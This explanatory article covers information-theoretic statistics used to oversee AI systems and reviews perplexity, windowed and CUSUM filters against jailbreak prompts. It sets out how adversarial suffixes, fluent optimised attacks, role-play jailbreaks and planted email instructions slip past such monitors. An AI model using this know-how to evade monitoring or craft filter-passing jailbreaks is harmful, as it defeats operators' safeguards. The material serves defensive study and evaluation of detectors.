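# Compressibility, perplexity, entropy and repetition as signals for AI oversight

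## What do compression ratio, perplexity, entropy and repetition measure?

Compression ratio, perplexity, entropy and repetition are statistics that describe how regular or predictable a text is. They are content-blind, meaning that no person or machine has to judge what the text means to compute them. People who build and oversee AI systems use them to screen prompts for attacks, choose training data, find out whether a model has memorised a document, look for hidden messages and notice when a model's output has broken down. The main alternative is a semantic monitor, which is a classifier or language model that judges a text by its meaning. Content-blind statistics usually need less compute, and a text's persuasiveness does not help it pass. However, a recipe for bread and a recipe for nerve gas get much the same score if both are fluently written.

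The theory comes from telecommunications. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) asked how briefly an engineer can encode a message for a telegraph or telephone line. He set meaning aside because the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". He instead treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, some more probable than others.

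### Surprisal and the averages built on it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. When an overseer uses a model's probabilities to score a text, that model is the reference model; call its probabilities q. The surprisal of a token, in bits, is

s(token) = −log₂ q(token | the tokens before it)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that adding is also more practical, because the product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

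Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = 2^((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n)

Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Under those probabilities, the letters of the text ABCD have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The total is 9 bits, or 2.25 per token, which gives a perplexity of 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If the reference model had instead given the last token a probability of 1/1024, the total would be 16 bits, the average 4, and the perplexity 16, the same as if every token were chosen from 16 equally likely options. That one improbable token would more than triple the perplexity. In a text of 400 tokens that otherwise averaged 2.25 bits, the same token would raise the perplexity only from 4.76 to 4.82, so a perplexity filter for attack prompts has to account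 for length.

Surprisal belongs to a particular text. Entropy belongs to a probability distribution, and is the average surprisal that the distribution gives to its own samples:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Shannon's four-letter source has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. The sample ABCD averages 2.25 bits because it is untypical. In the long run, half the letters are A, the letter with the lowest surprisal, and only an eighth are D. Shannon proved that almost all sufficiently long samples have a surprisal per symbol as close to the entropy as one likes. An overseer can use this to check whether a long text came from a given model at known settings. If it did, its average surprisal under that model should be near the model's own entropy. A text with a much higher average probably came from somewhere else.

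A language model's entropy can be computed at each position, before the model picks a token. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, so the maximum is 17.2 bits.

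Usually the text comes from one distribution, p, and the overseer scores it with another, q. The average surprisal is then the cross-entropy, and the amount by which it exceeds the entropy is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)) = H(p, q) − H(p)

A model that gives each of Shannon's four letters a probability of 1/4 has a cross-entropy of 2 bits per letter on that source, so the KL divergence is 0.25 bits per letter. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, though it is often treated as one. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 1/1024, the divergence is about 4 bits per toss. If the coin instead has a 1/1024 probability of heads and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is about 1 bit per toss.

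The last of these quantities compares two explanations of the same text. The log-likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = log₂ p₁(x) − log₂ p₀(x)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that two models, or two hypotheses about the text's origin, give to x. Its average over texts that really come from p₁ is D(p₁‖p₀).

Differences in logarithm base and tokenizer can make published figures misleading to compare. Deep-learning software commonly reports losses in natural logarithms. Changing the logarithm's base rescales surprisal by a constant but doesn't change perplexity if the base of the exponent changes too. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, distorts comparisons more. If it cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each token carries more of the surprisal, so perplexity per token rises even though the total surprisal is the same. Measuring bits per byte of the original text avoids this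 problem. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), which compares 56 open models as compressors, includes tokenizer efficiency in its measure for this reason.

### Why a predictor is a compressor

A letter's surprisal is also the number of binary digits an ideal code would give it. Shannon gave the four letters the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose lengths equal the letters' surprisals in bits. With these codes ABCD becomes 010110111, which has nine digits, matching its total surprisal of nine bits. No lossless code can average fewer binary digits per letter than the entropy of the source. Shannon's sequel, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), describes the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when the language is translated into binary "in the most efficient way".

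Real probabilities are seldom exact powers of 1/2, so a separate code for each token wastes a fraction of a bit per token. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the text as a whole. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and repeats this to the end of the text. For ABCD, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, then 1/512. The encoder then writes down a binary fraction that lies inside the last interval. A narrower interval takes more digits, and a width of 1/512 takes nine. The file's size is within about two bits of the text's total surprisal, however long the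 text is. The decoder runs the same model, finds which part of each interval contains the fraction, and recovers the tokens one by one.

Any predictor can be used as a compressor, and the average length of the compressed output is the cross-entropy. Language models are trained to minimise this quantity over their training text, so ordinary training is a search for a good compressor. KL divergence is the number of extra bits the encoder uses because the model is wrong. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it turns x into a file of ℓ(x) bits, one can treat 2^(−ℓ(x)) as the probability of x. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text, images and sound with gzip, a standard file compressor, though the results were poor.

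The compression ratio is compressed size divided by original size, so a low ratio means the text is regular. Some authors report the inverse, so a high value means the text is regular. Delétang and colleagues measured the following ratios, as percentages, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small image patches and random bytes.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
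| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| gzip, pieces of 2,048 bytes | 48.1 | 68.6 | 100.1 |
| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 100.8 |

These figures leave out the size of the model. With Chinchilla's parameters included, the "compressed" Wikipedia is 140 times as large as the original. That rules the method out for storing one gigabyte, but it hardly matters for oversight, which uses the score and doesn't need the small file. The slowness of such compressors matters less for the same reason. Yan and colleagues measured an existing program decompressing Wikipedia text at 14.3 kilobytes per second. Decompression is slow because the decoder must recover each token before it can predict the next. When only the surprisal is needed,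 the whole text is already available, so a model can score all its positions in parallel.

The small Transformer's row shows how much the compression ratio depends on the reference model. The Transformer compresses Wikipedia nearly twice as well as gzip does, but it makes the image data more than twice as large, because the bytes of a picture are very improbable to a model trained only on encyclopaedia articles. The choice of reference model also matters within text, though less. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) halved the compressed size of chatbot output in particular domains by fine-tuning a reference model on output from those domains. A threshold for perplexity or model-based compression ratio that suits one reference model therefore may not suit another.

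### What gzip finds

Gzip compresses text without a trained model, using a method called DEFLATE. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) defines the method. The compressor looks for strings that have already occurred within the last 32 kilobytes, and it can replace a repeated string of 3 to 258 bytes with a pointer that gives a distance and a length. It then applies a Huffman code, which assigns shorter binary codes to more common symbols, to both the pointers and the remaining characters.

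A language model's output in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a study of AI-text detection by Creanga and Dinu (2026), shows the first step. Asked to explain the food chain to a five-year-old, the model wrote: "The grass gets eaten by the bunny. The bunny gets eaten by the fox." In the second sentence, the compressor can replace the 19 characters of " gets eaten by the " (including spaces) with a pointer that means "go back 35 characters and copy 19". It doesn't need to understand the text to do this, and would find repeats in a log file or in Finnish the same way. But it would miss a paragraph repeated word for word 40,000 bytes later, because the first copy would no longer be in the window.

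Deutsch reports that this method usually shrinks English text by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which is a compression ratio of 0.33 to 0.4. Short texts compress much less well, for three reasons. First, *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) gives every file a header of at least 10 bytes and a trailer of 8. Those 18 bytes add 0.18 to the ratio for a 100-byte prompt, but almost nothing for a novel. Second, a short text has little earlier text for pointers to refer to. Third, a Huffman code fitted to the text must be stored with the compressed data, and for a few sentences the code table can take up more space than the code saves. The table of results above gives a rough measure of the last two effects. Cutting Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes raised gzip's ratio from 32.3% to 48.1%. Delétang and colleagues counted the header only once for all the pieces, so nearly all of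 that increase comes from the missing earlier text and the space taken up by new codes. Gzip ratios are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length.

No lossless compressor can shrink every file. There are fewer short files than long ones, so if some files get shorter, others must stay the same length or grow. In the table, every compressor that does reasonably well on other inputs leaves random bytes at 100% of their original size or slightly above.

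A repetition statistic isolates the part of this that a person can check by eye. It is the share of a text that consists of duplicated lines, paragraphs or word sequences; for sequences of k words, one common form is

repetition = 1 − (distinct sequences / all sequences)

The two sentences about the bunny contain 12 three-word sequences, of which 10 are distinct, so the repetition is 2/12, or 17%. Almost any English text is repetitive when k is 1, but when k is 10 only copying or a loop will register.

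### When the numbers disagree

All these statistics measure regularity, but they may rank texts in different orders. Creanga and Dinu took 200 samples from M4, a collection of matched human and machine writing, and computed each sample's gzip ratio and its perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| | Gzip ratio | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.541 ± 0.03 | 40.0 ± 19.3 |
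| Machine text | 0.587 ± 0.04 | 30.2 ± 12.2 |

The machine text was less regular than the human text when measured by gzip, but more regular when measured by perplexity. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose safe, probable continuations while drawing on a wider vocabulary than people do. The verbs offer some support for this, since the share of distinct verbs among all verbs was 0.762 in machine text and 0.572 in human text. A person writing about a subject keeps using the same few words for it. Gzip compresses those repeats easily, while GPT-2's probabilities depend on how well each word fits its context.

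Length may explain part of the gap. The human texts in the wider dataset had about 62 verbs each and the machine texts about 50, so the human texts were probably longer, and longer texts compress better and show less variety per word. Most of the machine text came from Bloomz, a 2022 model, and the spreads overlap heavily, so current systems probably won't show exactly these differences. The disagreement in direction still matters because writers in this field use "low entropy" loosely for both low perplexity and high compressibility, and machine text can have the first without the second.

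### Degrees of content-blindness

How sensitive a measure is to content depends on what its reference model has learned. Gzip is among the least sensitive because it uses only the text it is compressing.

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from the last few words only, by counting how often each sequence occurs in a body of text. Shannon illustrated the idea with samples of mock English. Letters drawn at random with equal probability give gibberish. Words drawn so that each follows its predecessor as often as it does in real English give stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly grammatical but meaningless. Shannon estimated that the structure of English over distances of up to about eight letters is enough to determine roughly half of what people write. He gave two extremes of redundancy in English. Basic English,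 a simplified language with 850 words, has very high redundancy, while James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* has so little that a filter for improbable text would probably reject it.

Even counts of word pairs reflect facts about the world. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of questions that people in Berkeley asked a restaurant guide, in which "want" is followed by "chinese" with probability 0.0065 and by "english" with probability 0.0011. These probabilities correspond to surprisals of 7.3 bits for "chinese" and 9.8 bits for "english". The sentence "I want English food" has a total surprisal of 15 bits, and "english" accounts for almost two thirds of it. Jurafsky and Martin note that the difference between the two words comes from what diners ask for, not from grammar.

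A large neural model conditions on thousands of preceding tokens and was trained on much of the written record. It assigns a low probability to a false date or a wrong capital city, much as it does to a spelling mistake, so its surprisal carries information about content. But surprisal combines every source of improbability into one number. A high score may come from a falsehood, a rare surname, a typing error, a string of code or an unfamiliar dialect, and the score alone doesn't show which. The language of the text also has a large effect. Yuan and colleagues found strong differences between languages in how well the 56 models compress text, so the same thought can look ordinary in one language and odd in another. A sentence that was in the training data gets an artificially high probability, whatever it is about.

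The overseer can also bring meaning back in on purpose. Put a written description d in front of the text, for instance "the writer wants to flatter the reader", and compute

log₂ q(x | d) − log₂ q(x)

This is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the same model with and without the description in its context. It is positive when the description makes the text more probable. The calculation is as mechanical as before, but the result now depends on what d means and how well the model represents that meaning. Auditors use conditioned likelihoods of this kind to look for hidden traits in models. Calling these measures content-blind would stretch the term, because they respond to meaning, though only in a limited way.

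### Thresholds, errors and the best possible test

A statistic becomes a detector when someone sets a threshold and flags every text on one side of it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Creanga and Dinu report results for a neural classifier trained to recognise machine text. At its default threshold, it caught 98.5% of machine texts but also flagged 76.3% of scientific abstracts written by people. At a very strict threshold, it produced no false positives, but its detection rate fell to 1.2%. Even a filter with a false positive rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms a day if it checks a million harmless prompts daily.

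The AUC (area under the curve, where the curve plots detection rate against false positive rate) sums up all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one:

AUC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative), with ties counting half

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Creanga and Dinu's tests, perplexity as a detector of machine text had an AUC of 0.755 on scientific abstracts and 0.497 on Wikipedia articles, which is about the same as guessing. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score does help separate the two groups but ranks them in reverse. The AUC gives equal weight to thresholds that no one would use, so a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a false positive rate low enough for a busy service. One should also check the AUC against the error rates. The classifier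 that flagged three quarters of the human abstracts has a reported AUC of 1.000 on abstracts. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a perfect ranking would leave some threshold that separates the groups, and Creanga and Dinu found none that worked well.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, identifies the best possible detector for one idealised situation. Suppose harmless texts come from a known distribution p₀ and harmful ones from a known distribution p₁, and the overseer will tolerate a false positive rate of at most α. The lemma states that no test has a higher detection rate than the one that flags a text x when its log-likelihood ratio, log₂ p₁(x) − log₂ p₀(x), exceeds a threshold chosen to make the false positive rate equal α. (If the ratio takes only separate values, the test may have to decide at random whether to flag texts exactly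 at the threshold.) Flagging x adds p₀(x) to the false positive rate and p₁(x) to the detection rate, so the overseer detects the most by flagging the texts with the highest ratio of p₁ to p₀ first, until the false positive rate reaches α.

A perplexity threshold is a likelihood-ratio test that uses only p₀, the model of ordinary text, and omits p₁, the model of harmful text. If the harmful texts were strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random, p₁ would be the same for every text of a given length. The ratio would then depend only on p₀, and flagging the texts with the highest surprisal would be the most powerful test possible. This guarantee weakens as harmful texts become less like random strings. If an attacker writes fluent prose, p₁ is close to p₀ wherever the overseer measures.

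KL divergence determines how much text a detector needs. Each token of harmful text adds, on average, D(p₁‖p₀) bits of evidence to the log-likelihood ratio. At 0.1 bits per token, a 10-token message provides one bit, which doubles the odds that it is harmful, and a 100-token message provides 10 bits, which multiplies the odds by about a thousand. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero and more text doesn't help the detector.

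## Can a statistical filter stop attack prompts?

A perplexity filter can stop attack prompts that look like gibberish, but it does little against jailbreaks in ordinary prose. Interest in such filters began after *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for adversarial suffixes. A successful suffix makes a chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse, and suffixes found using open models often work on closed ones such as ChatGPT. Because the search picks tokens only for their effect on the model's answer, it typically produces a jumble of word fragments, brackets and stray punctuation, to which a language model trained on ordinary text gives a very low probability.

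### The first perplexity filters

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 attack prompts. The prompts came from running GCG, an automated search for attack strings, on 67 harmful requests against Vicuna, a small open chatbot. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The only prompts that scored below 200 still contained the search's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks, which did not work as an attack.

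For comparison, they scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections, including questions about Wikipedia passages, requests for code and people's messages to GPT-4. Well-formed English mostly scored low, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best threshold they found was close to 1,000.

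To reduce false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helps because an adversarial suffix is added to a complete request, which makes the whole prompt fairly long, while many of the harmless prompts with enormous perplexities were very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and the paper's summary scores imply only about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless prompts. However, the training and test attacks came from the same search at the same settings, so the classifier may partly have learned the typical length of that batch. It also missed all 23 of the test set's handwritten jailbreaks, which have about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

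Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on five open chatbots, using each chatbot as its own reference model. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter is therefore designed to let these requests through and leave the chatbot to refuse them. It only has to detect the suffix in GCG prompts, and at most 1% of those prompts passed on any of the five models.

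The filter also raised false alarms, flagging an average of 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. A variant that separately scored each stretch of 10 tokens flagged an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the reference model to 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to turn away one harmless query in ten. They suggested using a high score to trigger other defences or to help identify malicious users.

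### Why a filter needs windows

Suppose a 200-token prompt ends in a 20-token suffix. The suffix tokens average 12 bits of surprisal and the other 180 tokens average 4 bits. The average for the whole prompt is

(180 × 4 + 20 × 12) / 200 = 4.8 bits

which is a perplexity of 2^4.8, or about 28. Without the suffix it would be 2^4, or 16. Plenty of harmless prompts score 28, so no sensible threshold would catch this one. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 2^12, or 4,096.

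A windowed filter avoids this dilution by cutting the prompt into short windows and using the highest perplexity among them. If the windows are 10 tokens long and lie end to end, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one of them, and that window has a perplexity of about 4,096. With 20-token windows, the suffix may fall half in one window and half in the next. Each window then averages 8 bits per token, a perplexity of only 256.

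Very short windows can cause more false alarms. An average over a few tokens is noisy, so a rare surname next to a typing error can push a harmless window over the threshold. A prompt also contains more short windows than long ones, and any of them could trigger the filter. A 200-token prompt has 20 windows of 10 tokens. If each harmless window had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag 9.5% of harmless prompts of that length. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths against suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and 10-token windows worked best on average.

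They also tested an adaptive adversary, who knows about the filter and searches for suffixes that are both effective and probable. Almost all of the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Making the suffixes that probable also made them less effective, and the attack succeeded about as often as the harmful requests did with no suffix. Shorter suffixes of 10 tokens did better, succeeding 52% of the time and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time.

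This was encouraging in 2023, because researchers had defeated most comparable defences for image classifiers. But Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the search methods available at the time, and newer methods find suffixes that are effective and readable.

### Finding where the suffix begins

A fixed window cuts the prompt at arbitrary places. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, instead work out from the surprisals where a suspicious stretch starts and stops. Their method labels every token as ordinary or adversarial and looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost. In simplified form,

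cost = (total surprisal of the tokens labelled ordinary) + b × (number of tokens labelled adversarial) + λ × (number of times the label changes)

Here b is the fixed number of bits assigned to each token in an adversarial string, and λ is a penalty on label changes that makes the method less likely to switch at every odd word. For each token, surprisal minus b is the log-likelihood ratio of adversarial string to ordinary text.

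With b = 8 and λ = 20, the 20-token suffix from the example above comes to 20 × 12 = 240 bits if labelled ordinary. If labelled adversarial, it comes to 20 × 8 = 160 bits plus 20 for the one label change, or 180 bits, so the method chooses the adversarial label. A lone typing error in the middle of a sentence, with a surprisal of 18 bits, stays ordinary because labelling it adversarial would take 8 bits plus 40 for two label changes. Those two changes would also be needed to label a common word such as "please" inside the suffix as ordinary, so it stays adversarial even though its own surprisal may be low.

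The method shows where the suffix is, as well as whether the prompt contains one. If the marking is correct, the operator can cut out the suffix and send the chatbot the bare request, which it will probably refuse.

### Ready-made checks

*Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, describes two perplexity checks that developers can turn on in their applications. Both use GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity.

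The prefix and suffix check covers prompts of more than 20 words. It scores the beginning and end of the prompt separately and flags the prompt if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold by scoring 50 GCG-style prompts and taking the second-lowest value. The detection rate it reports, 49 out of 50, follows from that choice and isn't evidence of how well the check would detect new attacks. The false positive rate of 0.04% is more informative. It is far below the rate Jain and colleagues measured, perhaps in part because the check skips short prompts.

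The length-per-perplexity check instead flags prompts that are long and easy to predict. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. Many handwritten jailbreaks are long and predictable because they set up an elaborate scene in fluent English. In NVIDIA's data, the median value was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other prompts.

The groups still overlap a good deal. At the default threshold, the check detects 31.2% of jailbreaks and has a false positive rate of 7.4%. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak, about 96% of the prompts it flagged would be harmless. NVIDIA staff looked through the false positives and found some mislabelled examples and many that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot.

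NVIDIA intends both checks for English only and warns that they produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. The library also fails open, so if the server that runs the checks goes down, requests go through and the calling application gets no error message.

Some attackers hide a request by writing it in a cipher or an encoding instead of adding a suffix. A filter for this doesn't need a language model. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the number of characters per token. A tokenizer gives a string its own token only if the string was common in the text used to build its vocabulary, so ordinary words take few tokens, while enciphered text breaks into many short pieces. The measure is in effect a crude compression ratio, with the tokenizer as the compressor.

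### Jailbreaks in ordinary prose

All of these filters except length-per-perplexity rely on the attack looking strange. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of a perplexity threshold on emails in which an attacker had planted instructions for Gemini, Google's model, to obey. The threshold worked extremely well when the planted text came from a search method that produces unreadable strings, but poorly when it came from a method that produces readable ones. The filter required little extra computation because a model already computes token probabilities in normal use.

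*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit from August 2026, tested a perplexity detector on 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. The prompts use role play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. In one, plane crash survivors need to know how to make weapons and drugs, and a cast of experts is there to answer. The researchers sent each prompt to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and scored the 600 conversations at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of the records, although the jailbreak had succeeded in 346 of them. Since each conversation was scored five times, that is about 70 successful jailbreaks.

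These prompts were already in circulation, and nobody had adapted them to get past a perplexity check. Alon and Kamfonas's filter also missed the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in 2023, and this result extends their finding to current models.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that no threshold could work without discarding most harmless traffic, but their evidence for this is weaker. They did not measure the filter's false alarms on harmless prompts, so we can't tell from the audit how many of these a lower threshold would have blocked. They also write that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, but don't explain how this fits with zero detections. The average success rate was 11.5% with the filter in place and 13.3% without any defence. Since the filter never detected anything, it can't have caused that difference, which is probably chance variation between runs.

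### Adding up small deviations

Automated attacks have also become more fluent. Methods such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter search for suffixes that read like normal text but still make the model comply. Each token of such a suffix may look only slightly unusual, but small amounts of evidence can add up over a long stretch. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, ICML 2026) uses this to detect attacks with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method E. S. Page published in 1954 for spotting when a production line starts to go wrong.

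Suppose each token t contributes ℓₜ bits of log-likelihood ratio in favour of "this is attack text" over "this is ordinary text". If an overseer knew that the suffix began at token ν, the evidence so far would be the sum of ℓ from token ν to token t. The starting point is unknown, so the overseer tries every possible one and keeps the largest sum, or zero if all the sums are negative:

Wₜ = max(0, the largest value of ℓ_ν + … + ℓₜ over all starting points ν ≤ t)

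There is no need to recompute all these sums at each token. The best sum ending at token t is either ℓₜ alone or ℓₜ added to the best sum ending one token earlier. Therefore

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from W₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. It estimates that the suffix began immediately after the last token at which W was zero.

The true ratio ℓ is unknown, because nobody has a reliable probability model of attack text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues replace it with a measure of how uncertain the model is. At each position they compute the entropy Hₜ of the model's prediction for the next token. They take the median entropy over the system prompt, m, as the normal level, and a measure of spread around that median, s, as the normal variation. The running sum then becomes

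zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

If h is 12 and k is 0, a single surprising token with z = 5 raises W to 5, and the ordinary tokens after it usually bring W back down. In a suffix where every token has z = 0.8, no single token looks extreme, but W reaches 12 after 15 tokens.

The constant k sets how much deviation the detector ignores. If z followed a normal distribution with variance 1, and its average rose from 0 in ordinary text to δ in the suffix, the log-likelihood ratio would be proportional to z − δ/2, so the best k would be δ/2. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set k to 0 in their main experiments. This makes the detector sensitive to slight shifts, but on ordinary text the sum then falls only by chance, so a long harmless prompt has more opportunity to drift over the threshold. With k = 0.5, the scores fell on all six models in the study. The theorems that prove CUSUM is the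 fastest possible detector don't apply here, whatever the value of k, because entropy deviations are not likelihood ratios and neighbouring tokens are not independent.

For each of the six models, the test set contained 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless ones. The attacks came from five automated methods, including GCG. The harmless prompts included questions in many languages and were chosen to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51. Windowed perplexity was the stronger baseline. The researchers tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and kept the best for each model.

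The reported scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks). Half of the test prompts are attacks, so a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Windowed perplexity: F1 | Windowed perplexity: AUC | CUSUM: F1 | CUSUM: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
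| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CUSUM does better than windowed perplexity on most of the models, though on Vicuna-7B it has no real advantage in F1 and a lower AUC. It is also better at locating the attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity, depending on the window.

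The error rates are still high. In a related test on LLaMA-2-7B with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, CUSUM caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts, while a windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. The researchers then replaced the harmless prompts with ones that had about three times the perplexity, as prompts from technical or multilingual users might. CUSUM flagged 18% of these, while the windowed filter, at the threshold that gave its best F1, flagged 99%. No service could block 18% of its harmless traffic, but it could use a score like this to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier.

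Most of the gain Alshaalan and Rodrigues report comes from using a running sum (CUSUM), rather than from the choice of entropy, the signal named in their title. On LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM reached an F1 of 0.87 with surprisal and 0.82 with entropy, while looking for the single most extreme token reached 0.73 with surprisal and 0.70 with entropy. They kept entropy because, they argue, the system prompt provides a baseline for it but not for surprisal.

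The advantage also disappears when the attack method is unfamiliar. The researchers set the threshold using all but one of the attack methods, then tested on the one left out. In three versions of this test, CUSUM's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 and windowed perplexity's was 0.47 to 0.51. These scores are lower partly because attacks made up a smaller share of the test prompts. The comparison somewhat favours windowed perplexity, since it could use whichever window turned out best for each case. Even so, an operator facing a new attack method shouldn't count on the gains in the table.

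The method also doesn't help with the handwritten jailbreaks in the audit, because it looks for the point where an ordinary request ends and an optimised suffix begins, and a role-play prompt has no such point. Pratap and colleagues tried a CUSUM over whole conversations, against attackers who split a harmful request into four innocent-looking turns. Their version took meaning into account, because its input was a score for how harmful each turn seemed. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, and in 15.1% of those that didn't. A running sum can detect an attack only if the scores tend to be higher once the attack starts, and here the individual turns looked harmless.

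### Perplexity in the Australian security manual

In June 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, added a control called ISM-1924 to its information security manual. For a while, the control recommended that applications built on large language models evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of user prompts to detect and mitigate adversarial suffixes.

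The Directorate revised the control in September 2025. According to the Information security manual's *September 2025 changes* (2025), it now covers generative AI applications in general and also aims to prevent unintended behaviour. The list of changes doesn't mention the removal of the word "perplexity". The March 2026 edition of the manual's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) calls for applications to check prompts for "adversarial inputs or suffixes" but doesn't specify a method. The Directorate gave no reason, but the new wording fits the evidence better. A perplexity check can find unreadable suffixes, but most of the other adversarial inputs that the control now covers are readable.

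The same edition contains ISM-2085, dated December 2025, which advises developers not to expose a model's exact confidence scores in user interfaces or in responses to other programs. If those scores include token probabilities, following the advice would deny attackers a precise signal of how close they are to a threshold. It would also prevent outside auditors from computing perplexity or entropy under the deployed model, which the CUSUM method requires. The operator could still run such filters internally.

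The Information security manual's *September 2026 changes* (2026) amend neither control but add several for AI agents. Under one of these, ISM-2158, applications should treat anything an agent retrieves from outside as untrusted, even after validating and sanitising it. Applications following that rule would not trust a web page more because its perplexity is normal.

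## What do these statistics do when training data is chosen?

Most of the text that a language model learns from comes from the web, so web pages reach the model long before any agent retrieves them. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive whose February 2019 snapshot holds about three billion pages and 24 terabytes of text. Nobody could read that much, and having a large model judge every page would be expensive, so developers rely heavily on statistics that take little compute to decide which pages to keep.

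### From web crawl to training set

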